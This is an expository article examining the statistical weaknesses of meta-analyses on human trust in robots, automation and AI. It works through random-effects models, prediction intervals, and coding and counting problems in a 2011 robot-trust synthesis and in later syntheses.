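# Weaknesses of the evidence behind meta-analyses of trust in robots, automation and AI

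## What trust meta-analyses pool, and how

A meta-analysis is a statistical summary of existing studies. Since 2011, human-factors researchers, many of them at the University of Central Florida, have used the method to work out what makes people trust robots, automated systems and AI. They put results from experiments and surveys on a common scale, then average them to measure how strongly each factor, such as the machine's reliability or the user's personality, is associated with trust.

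People who design or buy machines can use such numbers, because operators can trust a machine too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes pilots who failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators instead rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

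Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) produced one of the first of these syntheses, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory. They describe SWORD, a robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they thought it was unsafe. By contrast, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. A longer report on the same work, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), adds that the military's yearly budget for robot research had grown from about $40 million to almost $1 billion in twenty years. A designer cannot learn from stories like these whether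 to spend money on reducing breakdowns or on giving the robot a friendlier shape, but an average over many studies might help.

### Trust and its antecedents

In Lee and See's definition, trust is a person's attitude that someone or something else will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They may place this trust in another person or in a machine. Hancock and colleagues adopted this definition for their work on robots.

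Trust is an attitude, so it differs from reliance, which is a behavior. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. A trust questionnaire and a log of who switched the controller on therefore measure different things. Other researchers define trust as an intention or a behavior, which is one reason findings in this field can look contradictory. Lee and See's definition also includes vulnerability, so if people have nothing to lose, it is doubtful that their ratings express trust in this sense. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that research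 on humans and robots often overlooks vulnerability.

Lee and See wanted people's trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, rather than as high as possible. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. A pooled effect measures how much more people trusted one version of a machine than another, but it does not measure calibration. Higher trust is better only if the machine's capabilities justify it.

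Researchers call the things that raise or lower trust its antecedents, and Hancock and colleagues sort them into three groups. Human-related antecedents include expertise, workload, self-confidence and a general propensity to trust. Robot-related antecedents cover performance (reliability, failure rate, false alarms) and attributes (humanlike features, personality, how close the robot stands). Environmental antecedents include the team, its culture and the task. The sorting is partly a matter of choice, and an average for "human factors" depends on it. An operator's workload counts as human, while the demand to do several tasks at once counts as environmental, though that demand presumably causes much of the workload. *Trust in automation* (2015), a systematic review of 127 studies that shares its main title with Lee and See's paper, sorts the same factors under dispositional, situational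 and learned trust. It builds a model from the studies without averaging their results.

The later meta-analyses kept the same three categories, with slightly different names. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) widened the scope from robots to all kinds of automation. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) updated the robot analysis. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (online 2021, print 2023) drew on 65 articles about chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms.

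All of these meta-analyses have a practical purpose. Hancock and colleagues offer their estimates as useful for "design and training guidelines." The automation synthesis is meant for current and future systems, "especially in high-risk or extreme performance environments." The 2021 robot paper aims to promote appropriate levels of trust, which is the closest of these aims to Lee and See's. The AI paper makes a stronger claim, that its findings should let designers build systems that elicit higher or lower trust as they require. These claims are about machines in use, so it is fair to ask whether the pooled studies support them.

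### From a pile of articles to one number

Hancock and colleagues searched library databases, Google Scholar and the Army laboratory's technical reports for work on robots and trust. They also followed up reference lists and asked experts from the military, industry and universities what they had missed. They found 168 articles this way.

To be included, a study had to measure trust directly, as an outcome, and the trust had to be in a robot rather than a decision aid or other software. Participants had to have seen or dealt with the robot, physically or in a virtual setting, and the article had to report enough statistics for the reviewers to calculate an effect. Of the 168 articles, 78 concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 contained no empirical data, 23 did not measure trust as an outcome and 6 reported too few statistics, which left 19.

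Criteria like these determine what the average represents. A participant who watched a robot on a screen counts the same as one who worked beside it. Less obviously, the last criterion can exclude studies of real emergencies, which rarely have a comparison group. For example, Hancock and colleagues list an article on the rescue robots at the World Trade Center among those lacking the necessary data.

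Next, the reviewers put every result on a common scale. One experimenter asks for trust on a scale from 1 to 7, another from 0 to 100, so the raw differences cannot go into one average. As Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, explain, reviewers may need to convert what study reports contain into a consistent format. For experiments that compare two groups, the usual choice is the standardized mean difference:

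d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who work with a reliable robot rate their trust at 5.0 and people with an unreliable one at 4.4, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0. Then d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, is 0.60. A variant called g includes a correction for small samples. For surveys, reviewers use the correlation r, which runs from −1 to +1. By the conventional benchmarks that Hancock and colleagues adopt, a d of 0.50 or an r of 0.25 is medium, and a d of 0.80 or an r of 0.40 is large. An experiment that varies the robot's reliability can show that reliability changed trust, but a correlation doesn't show which came first.

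The last step is to average the effects. A study of 200 people estimates its effect more precisely than a study of 40, so it should count for more. The standard method, which Hancock and colleagues also used, weights each study by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error).

There is a decent case for meta-analysis. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers use, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies are too small to be convincing alone, and that combining differing studies can answer questions that no single study could. They also warn that meta-analyses can seriously mislead if reviewers neglect bias in the studies, variation between them, or unreported results.

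### One true effect or many

Three invented experiments illustrate the arithmetic. In each, half the participants get a robot that seldom fails and half get one that often fails, and everyone then rates their trust in the robot. With two equal groups, the variance of d is roughly 4 divided by the total number of participants (the exact formula adds a small term).

| Invented study | Participants | Effect (d) | Variance | Weight, fixed-effect | Weight, random-effects |
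|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 25 | 6.1 |
| B | 40 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| C | 200 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 50 | 6.9 |

Under a fixed-effect model the analyst supposes that one true effect lies behind all three studies, and that they differ only because each happened to draw different participants. Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2010), in *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis*, write the observed effect Y of study i, its weight W and the pooled effect M as

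Yᵢ = θ + εᵢ

Wᵢ = 1 / Vᵢ

M = Σ(Wᵢ × Yᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

where θ is the one true effect, ε is chance error and V is the study's variance. For the invented studies, M is (25 × 0.60 + 10 × 1.10 + 50 × 0.20) / 85, or 0.42. The standard error of M is √(1/ΣWᵢ), here 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval is M ± 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.21 to 0.64.

The standard error behind that interval is calculated only from the studies' weights, so the interval does not account for how much the observed effects (0.20, 0.60 and 1.10) differ. It would be the same if all three experiments had found exactly 0.42.

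The random-effects model makes room for disagreement. Here the analyst supposes that each study has its own true effect, because its robot, its task and its participants differ from the others', and that these true effects scatter around a mean μ:

Yᵢ = μ + ζᵢ + εᵢ

Wᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + T²)

The new term ζ is the distance between a study's true effect and the mean. T² is the estimated variance of those distances, and it measures heterogeneity, the variation beyond what chance in sampling participants would produce. A common way to estimate it starts from Q, the weighted sum of squared deviations from the fixed-effect average:

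Q = ΣWᵢ(Yᵢ − M)²

T² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C, where C = ΣWᵢ − ΣWᵢ² / ΣWᵢ

If the studies' results differed only by chance, Q would average k − 1, the number of studies minus one. In the example, k − 1 is 2, but Q is 7.85. Dividing the excess of 5.85 by C, which is 47.1, gives a T² of 0.124, so the standard deviation of the true effects, T, is about 0.35. I², the percentage of the variability between results that is due to heterogeneity rather than chance, is about 75%.

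Adding 0.124 to every study's variance makes the weights more equal. Study C falls from 59% of the total to 40%, and the small study B rises from 12% to 26%. The average rises to 0.57, and the confidence interval more than doubles in width, now running from 0.10 to 1.04. Deeks and colleagues caution that if small studies with striking results get published more easily, a random-effects average is pulled toward their results.

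They make no universal recommendation between the fixed-effect and random-effects models, and some statisticians defend the fixed-effect result as a description of the studies included. Borenstein and colleagues would reserve the fixed-effect model for studies that are functionally identical and conclusions limited to the population studied. Trust studies meet neither condition, because they involve different machines doing different jobs and their reviewers want to generalize. Only the random-effects model therefore seems appropriate.

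The choice also changes what a large number of participants can buy. If k studies have n participants each and individual scores have variance σ², the variance of the pooled effect in Borenstein and colleagues' simplified case is

σ² / (k × n) + T² / k

Adding participants shrinks the first term, but only adding studies shrinks the second. Even with unlimited participants in each of the three invented experiments, the standard error would fall only from 0.24 to 0.20 if T² stayed the same. So when a pooled effect rests on several thousand people, readers still need to know how many studies those people came from.

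### Which interval a deployment needs

Deeks and colleagues stress that a random-effects confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean effect, not how much the effects differ, "as may be commonly believed." With enough studies, the interval can become very narrow even when the effects differ widely.

The misreading is common even in medicine, where reviewers get more statistical help than most. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, checked 44 medical reviews with random-effects results and found none that correctly interpreted the pooled estimate as an average of differing effects. Of 31 reviews that did not use random effects, 26 had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity and gave no reason for ignoring it.

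Hancock and colleagues' 2011 robot paper reports an overall experimental effect of 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. They similarly take the interval's exclusion of zero as a sign that the effect is "consistently large." But the interval cannot show whether the effect is consistent across studies, because it is based only on sampling error and the number of studies. It leaves out the variance between studies, which is 0.16 in the same table, compared with 0.09 for sampling error.

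An army that buys a robot puts it into particular units for particular work. It needs to know what the effect might be there, and for that the relevant range is the prediction interval. The simple version that Deeks and colleagues give is

M ± t × √(T² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of M, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which grows large when studies are few. Because T² stands undivided under the root, the interval stays wide however many studies accumulate.

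Riley and colleagues show the difference with two imaginary sets of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug. Both sets give an average effect of −0.33 (negative is better) with a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18. In the first set the trials have similar results, so the average is a good estimate of the drug's effect anywhere. In the second the results vary, and the prediction interval runs from −0.76 to 0.09, which means the drug works on average but may not work at all in some places.

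For the three robot experiments, the prediction interval runs from −1.26 to 2.40, so reliability might greatly increase trust in the next setting or greatly reduce it. That range is too wide to be useful, and most of its width comes from having only three studies. With twelve studies of the same sizes, and the same average and T², the confidence interval would narrow to 0.33 to 0.80 and the prediction interval to −0.25 to 1.39. With an unlimited number of studies, the confidence interval would shrink to a point at 0.57, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.12 to 1.26.

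Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, 2025) propose also reporting the share of comparable studies expected to show a benefit or harm large enough to matter. In the limiting case, about 58% of settings would have an effect above 0.5 and about 5% would have an effect below zero. Those two figures could be more useful to a designer than the average.

Prediction intervals also depend heavily on the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. Deeks and colleagues encourage their use only when there are a reasonable number of studies, say, five or more, and no clear sign that small studies give different results from large ones. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, explain that conventional intervals can be too narrow because they do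 not fully account for the uncertainty in T² itself. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when the intervals capture the true effect about as often as they should on average. When only two or three studies have examined a factor, it may not yet be possible to say how much its effect varies.

### From the pooled number to a machine in use

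Suppose an army reads that reliability has a large pooled effect on trust, and wants to know whether fewer breakdowns will make its soldiers trust a new scouting robot. The pooled effect can help answer this only if the pool contains enough studies of reliability in particular, since an estimate of T² from two or three is close to a guess. Those studies must also be sound, with fair comparisons and questionnaires that measure trust rather than, say, liking. A random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases raise the effect about as much as they lower it, and Deeks and colleagues think this unlikely. Finally, studies must not be missing because of what they found. If experiments in which reliability made little difference were not published, the average is too high, and weighting by variance does not lower it.

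The soldiers also have to resemble the participants in whatever determines how they respond to a breakdown, which might be training or past experience with robots that broke down. Their task has to resemble the experimental one, including what a person stands to lose when the robot fails. The time span has to be similar too, because a soldier who has worked with a robot for months has had many more chances to revise a first impression than someone who has just started using it.

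A prediction interval covers these last conditions only as far as the pooled studies do. Analysts estimate T² from the differences between those studies, so it reflects only the people, tasks and durations in them. Twelve one-hour experiments could agree closely and give a narrow interval, yet contain no information about the second month of a deployment.

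## How few studies stood behind each factor in the 2011 robot meta-analysis

In their 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and all the factors combined, and an average experimental effect of 0.71. They concluded that the robot itself, especially its performance, influences trust most, that the environment has a moderate influence, and that there is little evidence for human factors. The technical report lists every effect size behind the averages and the paper it came from, so readers can count the studies of each factor. The listed effects give the ranking of factors much weaker support than the averages suggest.

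### What remained of 168 articles

Hancock and colleagues state that 19 of their 168 articles qualified, but their appendices list 18, and two of those describe the same experiment. The number of empirical papers found was 29 according to the journal article, but the technical report gives 29 as the number rejected. Ten studies supplied 69 correlations and eleven supplied 47 experimental effects, with four studies supplying both.

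The table combines the published results. A study counts in every row for which it has results, so the rows overlap.

| Category | Correlational studies (k) | N | Average r (95% interval) | Experimental studies (k) | N | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 10 | 1,228 | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 11 | 1,567 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Robot, all | 8 | 882 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 1,119 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) |
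| Robot performance | 5 | 607 | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 2 | 554 | 0.71 (none given) |
| Robot attributes | 5 | 686 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 8 | 1,119 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Human | 7 | 727 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 2 | 202 | −0.02 (none given) |
| Environment | 4 | 645 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 5 | 609 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) |

These rows are broad categories, and single antecedents have even fewer studies. The experiments cover ten antecedents. Three studies each looked at culture, the robot's proximity and the type of robot, and two each looked at communication and the participants' demographics. Reliability, the robot's behavior, its personality, its adaptability and the type of task have one study each. The correlations cover 17 antecedents, none with more than three studies. Hancock and colleagues give false alarms and failure rates as examples of performance factors, but neither appendix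 contains an effect for them. With at most three studies per antecedent in either set, an analyst could not estimate with any confidence how much a single antecedent's effect varies between settings.

### One experiment on reliability

The estimate of robot performance's experimental effect comes from two studies. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that this may cast doubt on the effect's stability, but they add that each study found a sizable effect, with averages of 0.71 and 0.74.

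The 0.71 comes from Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a University of Central Florida doctoral dissertation that Hancock co-supervised. Participants imagined that terrorists had released a dangerous chemical in an office building, and that unmanned vehicles were driving through it to look for terrorists, bombs and unconscious civilians. They watched short video clips on a computer and pressed a button to report what each showed.

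Two pilot experiments set the length and difficulty of the clips. In the third experiment, 140 people took part for course credit or $5. An automated aid advised 120 of them and was correct 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the group. The aid's reliability correlated at 0.29 with trust, which participants rated from 1 to 9, and at 0.66 with reliance. Ross measured reliance as the share of clips on which the participant agreed with the aid. Some of the correlation with reliance would appear even if participants ignored the aid, because a person who judges most clips correctly will agree more often with an aid that is usually right.

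The fourth experiment was the main one. It had 330 participants with an average age of 21, who received course credit or $8. They watched two video feeds side by side for 60 trials, which took about ten minutes. Except in a control group, a "teammate" gave preprogrammed advice on each feed. Both teammates were right 75% of the time, or both 95%, or one of each. Some participants believed their teammates were two students who had done the experiment before, while others saw pictures of two wheeled robots, of the same type or of different types.

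At the end, participants rated how much they had trusted each teammate's decisions. The average was 5.6 with two unreliable teammates and 7.1 with two reliable ones, a difference of about one standard deviation. Believing that the teammates were people made no significant difference. The average was 6.3 for human teammates, 6.4 for robots of different types and 6.2 for robots of the same type.

Ross ran quite a good experiment on reliability, with random assignment, roughly a hundred participants in each reliability condition, and a clear result. However, that result may not belong in an average about robots.

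The technical report lists nine effects of reliability from the dissertation. The means and standard deviations at the back of Ross reproduce eight of them to within 0.01, but for the ninth they give about 0.42, while the report's appendix has 0.76. The nine effects come from comparing the reliability conditions (high with low, high with mixed, mixed with low) separately for each kind of teammate. Three of them, 0.76, −0.08 and 1.12, describe trust in supposed human students, yet they count toward the effect of a robot's performance. These two problems happen to cancel out, and the six comparisons that involve robots still average 0.71 after the wrong value is corrected.

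Even the robot conditions fit the inclusion criteria badly. Hancock and colleagues excluded studies of trust in decision aids because a robot can move and act on the world, which a decision aid usually cannot do. Ross's title includes the phrase "decision aids," and the script for the robot conditions describes the teammates as "contrast detectors," meaning algorithms that analyze the video. The vehicles steered themselves in the story, but nobody rated how far they trusted the steering. A student's worry that software will mistake a stereo for a bomb differs from a soldier's fear that an armed robot will move unexpectedly.

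The 0.74 comes from a two-page 2010 conference paper by Tsui, Desai and Yanco, *Considering the Bystander's Perspective for Indirect Human-Robot Interaction*. It supplied twelve effects, six of them classed under performance. But those six concern how the robot behaved, and Hancock and colleagues summarize them as showing that participants trusted slower behavior more than faster. The individual effects range from −0.26 to 1.54.

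A robot's speed may well matter to a bystander, but a slow robot does not necessarily perform well. The pooled 0.71 therefore combines the effect of accurate advice with the effect of a machine's slowness. The two averages are close, but they measure different things, so their closeness is no reason to think either effect is stable. Only one experiment tests how reliability affects trust.

### Averages without a direction

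Human factors also rest on two experimental studies, with an average effect of −0.02. One study, Kidd's 2003 master's thesis, compared men and women and found a difference of 0.01. The other, by Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara (2005), compared age groups. Young adults trusted robots more than older adults did, with an average effect of −0.88, which is large by the benchmarks Hancock and colleagues use. The combined average looks like no effect, but it is not informative about either age or gender, since it seems that age mattered in one study and gender did not matter in the other.

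The average of −0.02 is also hard to explain. Equal weights on the two results, 0.01 and −0.88, would give −0.44. To get −0.02, the age study's −0.88 would need only about 3% of the weight. Because weights depend mainly on sample size, that study would have had about seven of the 202 participants, hardly enough to compare age groups.

For many factors, it is also unclear what a positive effect means. A positive effect of reliability would naturally mean that people trusted the more reliable machine more, but culture has no such natural direction. Rau, Li and Li (2009) found that Chinese participants trusted a robot much more than German participants did, which the appendix records as +1.70. Two other studies found slightly higher trust among American than Chinese participants, and the appendix records these differences as positive too, at +0.29 and +0.19.

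Subtracting in the opposite order would also be valid. If the German result came first, the simple average of the five environmental studies would fall from 0.54 to −0.14. The published 0.47 for the environment therefore depends partly on which country the reviewers put first.

### Five correlations between −0.44 and 0.86

The correlational analysis has more studies of performance, five in all, and its average of 0.34 has a narrow interval, from 0.25 to 0.43. The studies are by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), Kidd and Breazeal (2004), Looije, Neerincx and Cnossen (2010), Ross, and Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1998). Averaging the listed correlations within each study gives the following.

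| Study | Factors, as listed in the appendix | Correlations | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biros and colleagues | Predictability, reliability, dependability, level of automation | 5 | 0.62 |
| Kidd and Breazeal | Reliability | 1 | −0.44 |
| Looije and colleagues | Behavior | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ross | Reliability, level of automation | 11 | 0.03 |
| Tenney and colleagues | Level of automation | 1 | 0.86 |

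Only one of these five values, 0.20, comes anywhere near the published interval, and it too lies outside. Their simple mean is 1.27 / 5, or 0.25. Their standard deviation is 0.51, so the standard error of the mean is 0.51 / √5, or 0.23. With five studies the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.78, and the 95% interval is

0.25 ± 2.78 × 0.23, or about −0.38 to 0.89

On this calculation, better performance might go with much higher trust on average, or with somewhat lower trust.

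The published interval is so much narrower because, like the one for the overall effect, it leaves out the variance between studies. In the table of Hancock and colleagues, the sampling variance for performance is 0.01, and the interval matches this formula:

0.34 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 / 5), or 0.25 to 0.43

The same table gives the total variance of the correlations as 0.43. Using that value instead of 0.01 in the formula gives a wider interval, from −0.23 to 0.91. The published table therefore had enough information to show that the average was very uncertain.

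Hancock and colleagues checked whether the studies agree by dividing the variance from sampling error by a measure of the variance in the effects. They cite a rule that a result of 0.75 or more indicates homogeneity. The result is 0.03 for the performance correlations, and the highest in either table is 0.48. They comment that a small number of studies can produce low values, which is true, but it is also a reason for a wider interval.

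The recalculation is a simplification. It weights every study equally because the appendices don't list the sample size of each study, which is needed to reconstruct the weights. It also ignores the fact that correlations cannot go above 1. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near the ends. This brings the mean back to the published figure of 0.34, but the interval becomes −0.45 to 0.83. With only five studies, the exact limits are not very reliable, but every version of the interval that accounts for the disagreement between the studies includes zero.

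### Were these correlations about robots?

The two highest correlations probably have nothing to do with robots. Hancock and colleagues list *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*, by Biros and colleagues, among the articles they excluded for studying trust in automation, but they still include its five correlations. *Pilot Opinions of Cockpit Automation Issues*, by Tenney and colleagues, appeared in a journal of aviation psychology. Judging by the title, its correlation of 0.86 concerns how pilots see the automation in their aircraft.

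Robots are not always easy to distinguish from automation. The excluded articles on automation include Freedy and colleagues' *Measurement of Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration*. But if the aim was to keep robots separate, both high correlations should be excluded, which leaves three that average −0.07.

At least 13 of the 26 correlations that Hancock and colleagues list as robot factors match Ross's correlations between participants' personality scores and trust. These scores came from questionnaires, completed before the main experiment, on how readily participants saw human traits in things (including pets and gods), how much they trusted other people, and how complacent they were about automation.

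For instance, the first four entries under the robot's anthropomorphism (−0.07, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02) are, in the dissertation, correlations between trust and four measures of participants' own tendency to anthropomorphize. Two entries under the robot's reliability, −0.20 and −0.43, match correlations with trust in other people. The two under level of automation, 0.18 and 0.25, match correlations with complacency.

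These are human factors under the reviewers' own scheme. Hancock and colleagues name the propensity to trust as a topic that lacks studies, although Ross had measured something close to it in more than 300 people. The appendix omits the third experiment's correlation of 0.29 between the aid's actual reliability and trust. Using it in place of 0.03 would raise the mean of the five studies to 0.31, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.92.

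### What happens to the ranking

Showing that performance matters more than human factors or the environment requires evidence about the differences between these categories. The same simple calculation gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.51 for the seven correlational studies of human factors and −0.18 to 0.33 for the four on the environment. Both intervals lie mostly inside the one for performance, so the data are compatible with performance mattering most, but also with human factors mattering more than performance.

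Hancock and colleagues write that the intervals for human and environmental factors both include zero. In their table, the human interval begins at 0.00, but the environmental one runs from 0.02 to 0.20. The environmental interval does include zero when it accounts for differences between studies, so their statement is correct even though it contradicts the table.

The overall results are better supported. The overall correlation, recalculated in the same way from ten studies, is 0.29, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.52. For the overall experimental effect of 0.71, using the total variance in the published table widens the interval to 0.41 to 1.01, still clearly above zero. But these figures are averages over reliability, gender, nationality, slowness and every other factor studied. A designer cannot adjust "all factors," so it is hard to say what decision they could inform.

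### Many results from the same people

Hancock and colleagues report 69 correlational and 47 experimental effect sizes. Ross's dissertation supplied 26 of the correlational effect sizes. The dissertation and a two-page paper by Tsui and colleagues together supplied 24 of the experimental ones.

Effects from one sample are not independent evidence, because they come from the same people doing the same task and answering the same questionnaire. If those people happened to be unusually trusting of robots, or if the question was oddly worded, all the effects could be off in the same direction. A second sample would probably not have the same peculiarities.

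The loss of information is easy to calculate. If a study yields m effects, each with variance v, and the errors in any two of them correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

(v / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If m is 12 and ρ is 0.5, averaging the effects reduces the variance only to 0.54v, compared with 0.08v if they were independent. The twelve effects together therefore give slightly less precision than two independent ones.

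Ross's reliability conditions show an extreme case. With two robots of the same type, average trust was 7.21 in the high-reliability condition, 6.05 in the mixed one and 5.53 in the low one. The appendix lists an effect size for each of the three differences between these averages, but the difference between high and low (1.68 points) is the sum of the other two (1.16 and 0.52), so it adds no new information.

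Hancock and colleagues do not seem to have treated all these effects as separate studies. The figures for single studies in the experimental table are simple averages of the effects in the appendix, and k is the number of studies. They also write that they chose their software partly because it can handle effects that are not independent, although they do not describe the procedure.

Averaging within each study stops Ross's dissertation from counting 26 times. But the dissertation and the paper by Tsui and colleagues still account for about a third of the participants behind the overall experimental effect, half of those behind the effect of robot attributes, and all of those behind the effect of robot performance.

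### Why pool so few studies at all?

Hancock and colleagues warn that their correlational results come from a limited number of studies and may change. They ask readers not to conclude that human characteristics are unimportant, because the small effect may reflect a lack of research. In the technical report, they also call the data "only weakly diagnostic of what warfighters do in the real world," since the studies did not require anyone to depend on a robot for their safety. The journal article omits that sentence, and its main practical lesson is that designers should consider a robot's performance and attributes the primary drivers of trust. Such firm advice is hard to reconcile with the warnings.

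The 2011 analysis still had some value. Earlier reviews of trust in robots had been descriptive, yet armies were already buying robots. Hancock and colleagues argue that without more experiments, knowledge would keep depending on anecdotes and engineers' case studies. Their search showed which topics had hardly any research, such as training, workload and false alarms. They also included theses and conference papers, which many reviewers would have missed, and published the individual effects, which lets others check the averages.

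One pattern in the appendix looks fairly solid. Three separate experiments compared a robot in the same room with one that participants saw remotely, and in all three people trusted the robot in the room more, with average effects of 1.03, 0.37 and 1.45. A plain list of the studies is enough to show this pattern. It is hard to see in the pooled figure for robot attributes, 0.47, which also includes results on the robot's size, social skills and adaptability. Giving the eight studies in that pool equal weight and allowing for their disagreement produces an interval from −0.11 to 0.99.

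## What later and larger meta-analyses changed

By 2021, reviewers had several times as many studies of trust to pool as in 2011. Robot performance became a well-studied factor, as did whether an AI system gives explanations. Many other factors still have fewer than ten studies each, partly because reviewers added new questions as well as new data with each synthesis.

### More studies, spread over more questions

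The first big expansion was *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. It combined 164 differences between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies, compared with 11 and 10 studies respectively in the 2011 robot paper. With the wider scope, the overall experimental effect fell from 0.71 to 0.48, while the overall correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.34.

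The average experimental effect of human factors changed most, from −0.02, based on two studies, to 0.49 in 2016. That is nearly as large as the 0.53 for the automation itself. The correlations still differ a lot, at 0.16 for human factors and 0.41 for automation. So the user appears to matter about as much as the machine in the experiments, but less in the correlational results. There were too few studies of environmental factors for any estimate.

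There was no general shortage of experiments. The 2015 review *Trust in automation* found 127 eligible studies published between January 2002 and June 2013, while the 2016 synthesis pooled 46 at most. Their criteria differed, but poor reporting probably explains some of the gap. McKenna and colleagues, who searched for robot studies from 2011 to mid-2020, narrowed 5,309 records to 85 candidate articles. Only 21 studies remained after they dropped those that didn't report the necessary group sizes, means and standard deviations.

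*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* divided 65 articles among five subcategories (human characteristics, human abilities, AI performance, AI attributes and the task) and four kinds of AI. This gives 20 combinations, with an average of about three articles each if every article covered only one. Every category predicted trust significantly, but the paper identifies areas with no empirical research. It went online in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so it covers only earlier chatbots.

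There was even less research on children. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children’s Trust in Social Robots*, screened 414 papers and kept 20 studies with 52 effects. They separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as believing that it will keep a secret. Too few studies examined the child's characteristics or the situation, so Stower and colleagues pooled only the effects of the robot's features.

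*Evolving Trust in Robots* is the main update on adults' trust in robots. Its abstract gives no study counts or correlations, but Kalluri (2026) reports them second-hand in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, including counts of 66 studies of robot performance and eight of team factors.

Two meta-analyses from 2025 are larger. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies of a single factor, explainability, in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies that compared a machine partner with a human one, in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They analyzed 23 kinds of response separately and required at least five studies for each.

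| Synthesis | Thinnest category (studies) | Thickest category (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| *Evolving Trust in Robots*, as Kalluri reports it | Team factors (8) | Robot performance (66) |
| Stower and colleagues | Robot errors and social trust; robot behavior and trust in competence (1 each) | Robot features and social trust (8) |
| McKenna and colleagues | Large robots close by (3) | Robots of uncertain competence (7) |
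| Zhou and colleagues | Workload; naturalness (5 each) | Likeability of the partner (28) |
| Atf and Lewis | Explainability (90) | Explainability (90) |

Some meta-analyses on related topics are larger. *From Tools to Agents* covers 287 effects and over 119,000 people, but it is about acceptance of AI rather than trust in it. A person can accept a system because an employer requires it, without trusting it much.

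### Why the correlations rose

If Kalluri's figures are right, every robot correlation went up between 2011 and 2021.

| Category | 2011: r (studies) | 2021, as Kalluri reports it: r (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.60 (66) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.45 (24) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | Ability 0.27 (12); characteristics 0.22 (19) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | Team 0.27 (8); task 0.17 (13) |

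These figures need checking against the 2021 paper before anyone relies on them. Kalluri describes that paper as a synthesis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, but elsewhere as one of 142 studies with 7,458. The second pair of numbers is the sum of the six rows. A study can count in more than one row, so 69 studies could be counted 142 times. But the rows should then contain at least as many participants as the full set of studies, unless some studies fit none of the rows. They contain 311 fewer.

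If the correlations are correct, most of the rise needs no special explanation, because the 2011 averages were very uncertain. All of the later values for performance, human factors and the environment lie inside the 2011 intervals once those intervals allow for disagreement between studies.

The increase for robot attributes, from 0.03 to 0.45, is larger, and different coding may explain much of it. At least half of the correlations that Hancock and colleagues listed as robot factors in 2011 seem to describe participants' personalities instead, including several near-zero correlations listed under anthropomorphism. Sorting these results correctly would remove those low values. It would affect the performance mean less, since correcting the value from Ross's dissertation raises that mean only slightly.

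The newer studies may also have found stronger relationships. With two equal groups, a correlation can be converted to a difference in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

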